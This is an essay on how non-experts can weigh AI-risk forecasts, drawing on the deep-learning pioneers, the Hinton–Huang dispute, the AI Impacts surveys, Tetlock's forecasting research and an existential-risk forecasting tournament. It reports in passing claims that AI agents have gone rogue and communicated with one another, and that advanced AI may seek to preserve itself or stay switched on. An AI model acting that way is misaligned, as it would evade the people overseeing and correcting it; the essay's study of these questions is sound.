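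Hinton's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check in principle, but he often leaves out the details needed to check them. Asked in December 2025 for his predictions for 2026, he said that AI would become able to replace "many, many jobs", according to Fortune (2025). He didn't say how many, and AI could be able to do a job that a person still holds, so almost any outcome would fit. He also said that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, but other people had measured that trend.

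A forecast Hinton made in late 2026 is a better test of his judgment. He compared the attack on Hugging Face to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and said that an AI "Chernobyl" would follow by the end of 2027. He gave the example of a temporary shutdown of financial or energy systems. If no such incident has occurred by then, a non-expert can count the forecast as a miss without knowing anything about neural networks. If one has, it will show that he judged the near-term dangers well, though not that extinction is likely.

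### What two warnings and a dissent add up to

Suppose a reader who has heard nothing from the pioneers puts the chance that AI poses a serious risk at 5%. The reader then learns that one pioneer is alarmed, and assumes this pioneer is twice as likely to be alarmed if the risk is real as if it isn't, say 60% versus 30%. These numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and doubling them gives 2 to 19, or a 9.5% chance. The reader then hears from a second, equally reliable pioneer who independently became alarmed, and from a third who is not alarmed. A pioneer with the same reliability would fail to raise the alarm 40% of the time when the risk is real and 70% when it isn't, so the third pioneer's lack of alarm multiplies the odds by 40/70, or about 0.57.

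| What the reader learns | Effect on the odds | Chance of a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 5% |
| One pioneer is alarmed | × 2 | 9.5% |
| A second, independent pioneer is alarmed | × 2 | 17.4% |
| A third pioneer dissents | × 0.57 | 10.7% |

If the second pioneer only echoed the first, the second warning adds no evidence and the reader's estimate is 5.7%, barely above where it began. The two warnings could therefore roughly double the estimate or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how independently Bengio and Hinton reached their views.

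The evidence is mixed on whether Hinton and Bengio reached their views independently. Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023, weeks before Hinton left Google and made his own fears widely known, so he was not simply following Hinton's public lead. LeCun shares much of their background and reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that their common training did not force them to agree. But Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and reacted to the same few systems at about the same time.

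They now also campaign together. In September 2026 both co-wrote a paper on a possible intelligence explosion with scientists from AI laboratories. On 13 October they joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. A reader who has already counted their earlier warnings should not count each joint statement as two more, though the reasons in the paper may deserve attention whoever wrote it. Their degree of independence is probably somewhere between what the two calculations assume, which would put the reader between 5.7% and 10.7%.

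The result also depends on who counts as a pioneer. There are three here because a prize committee chose three people in 2018. If the reader adds Jürgen Schmidhuber, who considers the fears misplaced, and gives his dissent the same weight as LeCun's, the result falls from 10.7% to 6.4%. The reader's initial estimate matters even more. With the same two independent warnings and one dissent, someone who began at 1% ends at just over 2%, while someone who began at 50% ends at about 70%. These two readers would still disagree, though each could reasonably claim to have taken the pioneers seriously.

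*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. It describes a friend of the author who rejected the arguments about AI risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023, then sharply changed his mind. The essay advises giving the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but giving any single expert less weight on this question than on most others. This seems right. The friend heard one alarmed pioneer, and on the invented numbers above, that should have made a real but modest change to his estimate, from 5% to 9.5%.

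### Hinton and Huang

In the second half of 2026, Hinton's authority became the subject of a public argument with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power most of the leading AI systems. Hinton had for some time put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he had called a "wild guess" in an earlier interview, according to Fortune. He repeated the phrase on CNN in August and said that there was too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. On 9 September a BBC presenter asked him about a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He said that nobody knew how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports.

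Huang disagreed completely, saying there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). On Ezra Klein's podcast on 23 September, he said that Hinton's figure was not grounded in science or research, and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang also said that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. He claimed that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, citing Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

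Huang is right that Hinton's number is a guess, even though Hinton has a Nobel Prize. Hinton himself told NDTV Profit in September that the 10% to 20% was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. He and the journalists who quote him have also attached similar figures to different events, so a non-expert who wants to defer to his estimate must first decide which one to use. In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. At other times the 10% or 20% has referred to AI taking control, to the collapse of society or to the death of everyone within ten years. The last of these is much more specific than the others, and a careful forecaster would normally give it a lower probability.

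But Huang's 0% has the same weakness. He offered no research for it, and ruling something out takes more evidence than saying it might happen. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Hinton said on CNN in October that nobody could accurately calculate the risks of a technology that had never existed before. The two forecasts don't directly contradict each other, since Huang was talking about 2030 and Hinton usually means a longer period. Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions failed is false, because Hinton was right about neural networks.

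Hinton also replied that Huang has a large financial interest in selling chips, which is true but does not show that Huang is wrong. He gave his best reply in the Guardian on 13 October, saying that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows why a rough figure can be enough to act on. Most passengers would also refuse to board at 2%, so they don't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 20%. The comparison works less well as an argument for slowing AI down, because a passenger can wait for another bus, whereas slowing AI would delay benefits that Hinton himself expects, such as new drugs and better cancer treatment. The passenger also assumes that whoever gave the warning had some way of knowing the bus's condition.

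In the same interview, Hinton said that AI agents had now gone rogue and communicated with one another, which people had called science fiction a few years earlier. He deserves some credit if he predicted this, but the fact that critics laughed at the idea doesn't show that he did. To count it in his track record, we would need a dated statement in which he said what would happen and roughly when.

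By late November Hinton had also answered the charge that his warnings were irresponsible. According to 21世纪经济报道's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026), he said it would be irresponsible for researchers who believed that AI threatened human survival to keep silent. He is surely right, and the same duty would apply even if his belief were mistaken. For a non-expert, his decision to speak is good evidence that he is sincerely worried, but it does not make his 10% estimate any more reliable. A reader who trusts him should treat his alarm as one piece of evidence and not adopt his number.

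## The case for polling the whole field

The three pioneers are a very small sample. A poll can put the same questions to thousands of researchers, including many whom no journalist has interviewed, and show how common each view is. Someone who has heard only Hinton and LeCun doesn't know whether most of their colleagues agree with one of them or fall somewhere in between.

A poll also lets individual mistakes cancel out. If one researcher expects AGI in 2035, another expects it in 2055 and it arrives in 2045, each is wrong by ten years but their average is exactly right. When people make different mistakes, the average of their guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

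### Who counts as an expert

The choice of whom to poll can largely determine the result. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 100 said in more than 50 years or never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave machines a 50% chance of doing Nobel-level research by 2045. People who think AGI is impossible seldom go to conferences about it, so the two polls differed in their audiences as well as their questions.

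Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe both of these polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own, a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and asked when there would be a 50% chance that one existed. They also asked how likely such machines, once they existed, were to lead to an existential catastrophe.

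| Group | Replies | Median 50% date | Average chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The groups roughly agreed about dates but not about catastrophe. People from the philosophy and AGI conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so their views largely determined the overall figure of 18%. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, which probably helps explain why so many attendees replied. The 18% may still be the better estimate, since a philosopher who has spent years on the subject may see dangers that a specialist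 in computer vision has never considered. But a reader who saw only that figure would not know how much it depended on who attended a few conferences.

The same poll shows that a majority of experts can overlook a promising method that a minority recognizes. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and only 40% chose artificial neural networks, although they could choose as many as they liked. They answered in the months after Hinton and his students won the ImageNet contest. A non-expert who followed the pioneers then would have had a better idea of which method was about to succeed than one who followed the poll.

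### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It now defines an expert as anyone who published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. Outsiders can check who qualifies, and Grace can't favour people who agree with her. But the rule gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as Hinton, and it excludes most economists, though some of the questions are about jobs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes economists as well as computer scientists.

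*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would use the machines.

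Each respondent paired three years with probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date is not the year by which most respondents expect such machines.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey was larger. The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2042.

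| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the forecast date for every task was 2061, so it barely moved in six years and then moved 13 years earlier in one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers presumably learned something from them. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, with 11 of the 32 moving later. Respondents already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, the gap between the two shifts suggests that part of the 13-year change came from a general change of mood.

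The 2042 date is also already old, as researchers gave it almost two years before the end of 2026. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented among them, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This could matter, since Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

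A newer but much smaller poll got very different results. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and 22% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 44% expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is far easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone, so both polls could describe researchers' opinions correctly.

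### How the wording changes the answer

The last column of the table shows how much wording matters even within one survey. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. In 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. The two should have been about the same, because a machine that can do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply can do a surgeon's job. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents expected people to build AI that was better at everything and then "sit on that for several generations".

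Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have taken the question about occupations to mean that employers would actually replace their workers. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured a surgeon at work may find full automation harder to imagine. That might make their later date more realistic, or they may just assume that something hard to imagine must be far away.

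A second difference in wording moved the date by 17 years. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% date at 2040 and the second group's put it at 2057. AI Impacts counts the two versions equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate. The widely quoted 2047 therefore depends partly on the surveyors' choices. Grace made the same point about an earlier round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), where she called it biased to leave the answers about occupations out of the main estimate.

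The trend is more trustworthy than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical between surveys. Even the later of the two dates from the 2023 survey was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined date from the 2022 survey. A non-expert can reasonably conclude that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, even without knowing whether to plan for 2042 or 2098.

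The results on extinction need similar care. AI Impacts asks how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their minds. On three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer than half had done so, the median would have been lower.

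A different question can also make the same researchers look unworried. Portfolio reports that when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team sorted thousands of written answers by hand, and concludes that researchers' concerns are more immediate than stories about extinction suggest. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns similarly. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said this about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

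AI researchers disagree about what to do. In 2024, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. Grundmann's advice to side with a large majority of scientists therefore doesn't settle whether to pause AI. Although researchers rarely ask for less research, the advice does support more work on AI safety, which 72% favoured.

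### Why researchers disagree

The AI Impacts surveys show how far researchers disagree but give less evidence of why. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind this disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

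The answers formed two clusters. People who thought they could always turn AI off also tended to think future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Hinton and LeCun disagree in much the same way. But the two camps overlap, since 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

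Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. One of these is instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this. The gap in knowledge is real but smaller than the abstract suggests, since 63% had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, and the other 37% must therefore have known at least a little about it.

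People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so this finding does not necessarily show that studying the arguments makes researchers worried, or that the unworried majority's views should count for less. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge to which Field himself belonged. The essay *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares this kind of problem to polling philosophers of religion about God. Most of them are theists, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed. Field's most worried respondents also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

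Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, which would be ten of the 111 people, but the real number seems to be smaller. Field's percentages for each profession fit 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers. The average ratings he reports for that group are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if seven people had answered. His survey is useful for identifying which beliefs go together, but so few people can't show what safety researchers in general think.

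### Who replies

In December 2024 about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, down from 15% in 2023. A commenter on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, then such people, who made up 51% of respondents in 2024, would be about 26% of those invited.

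Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey, the median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, but much of the difference probably came from who chose to attend.

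AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that its surveys have much less of this problem. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, so even those with little interest had a reason to answer. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, which suggests that questions about extinction didn't put them off. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, adds that most groups responded at similar rates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to see more danger, so that bias made the results slightly too optimistic.

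The best reply is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines more intelligent than people also gave a median answer of 5% in 2023. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear, so this is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result. People who found the whole subject silly may still have stayed away. The finding also casts doubt on what the 5% is worth, because if respondents who could barely remember discussing the subject gave the same median as the whole group, the answer may owe little to expertise.

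Critics have also objected to the surveyors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity, and reports criticism that this focus distracts from discrimination and other present harms. AI Impacts answers that it has had no trouble finding funders and so has little reason to please them. That is only partly reassuring, since surveyors can share their funders' views without trying to please them. The published questions and stable wording are better protection, because critics can check them.

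### Shared assumptions

Even if every researcher responded, a survey would still reflect the mistakes that the whole profession makes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People seldom spend a career on AI if they expect it to fail. Respondents may also overestimate how hard their own work is to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common category of answer was computing and mathematics.

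Shared mistakes greatly reduce the benefit of a large sample. Suppose that all respondents are equally accurate, and that r is the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always make the same error. The average of n such people is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation is 0.2, 1,580 respondents are equivalent to about five independent ones. If it is 0.02, they are equivalent to about 48. Nobody knows the true correlation, but unless it is almost zero, a survey of 2,778 researchers is hardly more informative than one of 1,580. Asking people with different training would help more than asking more authors from the same conferences.

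For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled a panel of 272 experts in late 2025. The panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The final answers are therefore not independent, but experts who have misread a question or overlooked an argument have a chance to notice, and anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous name.

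On average, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The panel was judging something much less extreme than extinction, so its estimates are less alarming than they sound next to the AI Impacts results. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues warn that the different thresholds may not be equally severe and that experts may have had different ones in mind. The study is more useful for its ranking, in which AI with dangerous capabilities came at or near the top, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe.

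### Whether researchers can forecast

The hardest objection to any of these polls is that AI researchers may be poor at forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack experience of forecasting and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. The large effects of wording support the objection, because people with a settled estimate should give nearly the same answer however someone phrases the question. The direction of the changes also supports it, but weakly. A good forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go one way as the other, but each new survey has given an earlier date for a 50% chance that AI can do every task. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, and the first was only one year.

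Very small probabilities are particularly hard to estimate. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI Impacts' respondents would react the same way, their 5% means very little. AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that someone who really believed in a one-in-a-million risk would have typed 0% or 1%. The second point is a good reason to doubt that respondents mistyped their answers, but a weaker reason to doubt that people with no definite belief settled on 5% because it sounds small.

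AI Impacts' main defence of its surveys doesn't require the forecasts to be accurate. The organisation says people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The surveys showed that this assumption was false. They also show that few researchers share LeCun's confidence or give an estimate as high as 50%. These findings only require respondents to report their opinions honestly. To use 2042 as a planning date, a government would also need some reason to think that respondents can predict events many years ahead, which publishing a paper at NeurIPS doesn't test.

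## The case for forecasters with scored records

A forecasting tournament directly tests whether someone can predict events. The organisers ask for probabilities of precisely worded events, such as a government falling before 31 December, and later compare every answer with what happened. This counts misses as well as hits, so it produces the kind of track record that Goldman valued most. People who trust such records argue that forecasting is a skill of its own. They think a good forecaster who has read about AI for a few weeks may predict its progress as well as someone who has built it for 20 years, and that only scored predictions can show whether this is true.

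### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored the predictions of political experts for almost 20 years. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and asked them 82,361 questions, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Someone who knew nothing could rate all three equally, which gave Tetlock a baseline. In 2005 he reported that the experts had done no better on average than random guessing.

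Tetlock also tested whether famous experts were more accurate, and found that sceptics were closer to the truth than optimists. The optimists' view, which he describes in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, is that newspapers and broadcasters weed out pundits who keep getting things wrong. The sceptics thought the media care more about pleasing their audiences, so famous experts might even be less accurate. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary that the better known and more often quoted the experts were, the less reliable their guesses tended to be. Accuracy also fell as self-confidence rose and, beyond a certain point, as knowledge of the subject deepened.

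Tetlock's explanation uses an old distinction between hedgehogs, who interpret most events through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and qualify their conclusions. He said in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs had made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, but that foxes clearly had the better average. People remember a hedgehog's great successes and forget its failures. Journalists also prefer confident guests, so they tend to make hedgehogs famous.

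This finding is a good reason not to count fame in a forecaster's favour, but it is only weak evidence against Hinton or LeCun. They first became famous for research, whereas Tetlock's experts were famous for commenting on events. However, their long bet on neural networks resembles a hedgehog's success, so Tetlock's results are a reason to give their poorer record on the pace of AI at least as much weight as that success.

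Tetlock later looked for people who forecast unusually well. From 2011 to 2015 he helped lead a team in a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Most questions had an answer within about a year. After each year the team called the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers "superforecasters", whatever their jobs or degrees. They mostly stayed ahead in later years, which they would not have done by luck alone.

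### How a score rewards honesty about doubt

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Philip Tetlock said that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election, while the most overconfident had said 95% or 98% (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Knowledge at Wharton). She lost, so a forecast of 70% scored 0.49 and a forecast of 98% scored 0.96. If she had won, they would have scored 0.09 and 0.0004. The 98% forecast would have scored about 0.09 better than the 70% forecast if she had won, but it scored 0.47 worse because she lost.

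A forecaster's score on one question reveals little, because events with a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. An average over many questions is more informative. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives superforecasters a score of 0.081 on a benchmark that compares people's forecasts with those of language models. That is far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, but scores depend on how hard the questions are, so we can compare two forecasters fairly only if they answered the same questions.

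### Past predictions about human-level AI

Many people in the 1960s published dates for AI's arrival, though no one ran tournaments about it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 such predictions, made from the 1950s onwards, in *How We're Predicting AI* and found that experts' dates looked almost the same as non-experts'. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on when AI would arrive.

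The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Schmidhuber and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them.

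| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups differ a good deal, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. AGI researchers gave dates similar to the futurists' and much earlier than other AI researchers'. That may be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Published predictions also lean early because optimists have more reason to publish, as AI Impacts points out in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but the database seems to count his whole survey as one prediction.

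Even without the error, the comparison could not have shown that experts were inaccurate. Two groups that give the same dates can both be right, and most of the dates had not yet passed. Similar dates would suggest only that the experts' extra knowledge made little difference to their answers.

The correction doesn't affect another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. They list conditions under which psychologists have found that experts judge well, such as repeating the task, getting prompt feedback and being able to split the problem into parts. Predicting when AI will arrive clearly meets only one condition on the list, which is that people expect some errors. This is a reason to doubt AI researchers' dates, but it is equally a reason to doubt anyone else's, including a superforecaster's.

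### The 2022 tournament on human extinction

In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

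The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The last row compares the superforecasters with only the AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
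| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

So the AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Most of the AI experts were still far less alarmed than Hinton, whose estimate of 10% to 20% usually refers to an AI takeover rather than human extinction.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of discussion, neither side had materially moved the other. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their existing views when there is little risk that events will soon embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

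The format may have contributed to the stalemate. Participants mostly exchanged written comments, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the original reasoning by then. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Such an exchange is a poor substitute for two people questioning each other until they find where they disagree, so its failure doesn't show that evidence or argument could never bring the groups together.

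The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which focuses on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between 3% and 0.38% may therefore reflect who volunteered as well as what AI experts know.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant events they paid people partly for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This could support the superforecasters, because people who understand opposing views may have weighed them better. But the same pattern would appear if worried people simply misjudged how unusual their views were, which would not make them wrong about AI.

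### What happened to the shorter forecasts

By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters by more. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores were:

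Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible score. They differ only slightly, even though the experts had given the event almost four times the probability. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI should then have favoured the experts by nearly four to one.

The other three AI results concerned standard tests for language models. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. On all three, models scored higher than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result and, in brackets, the Brier score it would earn as a yes-or-no forecast.

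| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% (0.823) | 21.4% (0.618) |
| MMLU | 7.2% (0.861) | 25% (0.563) |
| QuALITY | 20.1% (0.638) | 43.5% (0.319) |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% (0.955) | 8.6% (0.835) |

The experts did better every time, although they too gave each result less than a 50% chance. But a forecaster who misjudged the general pace of AI progress would probably get all four wrong, so these are not four independent tests.

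The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Four related questions are too few to show whether the AI experts understood their subject better, or whether specialists generally expect too much of their own technology and were lucky with AI.

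Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is a success for the superforecasters, who kept up with specialists in several fields without being specialists themselves. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about figures that change slowly, which suits such rules.

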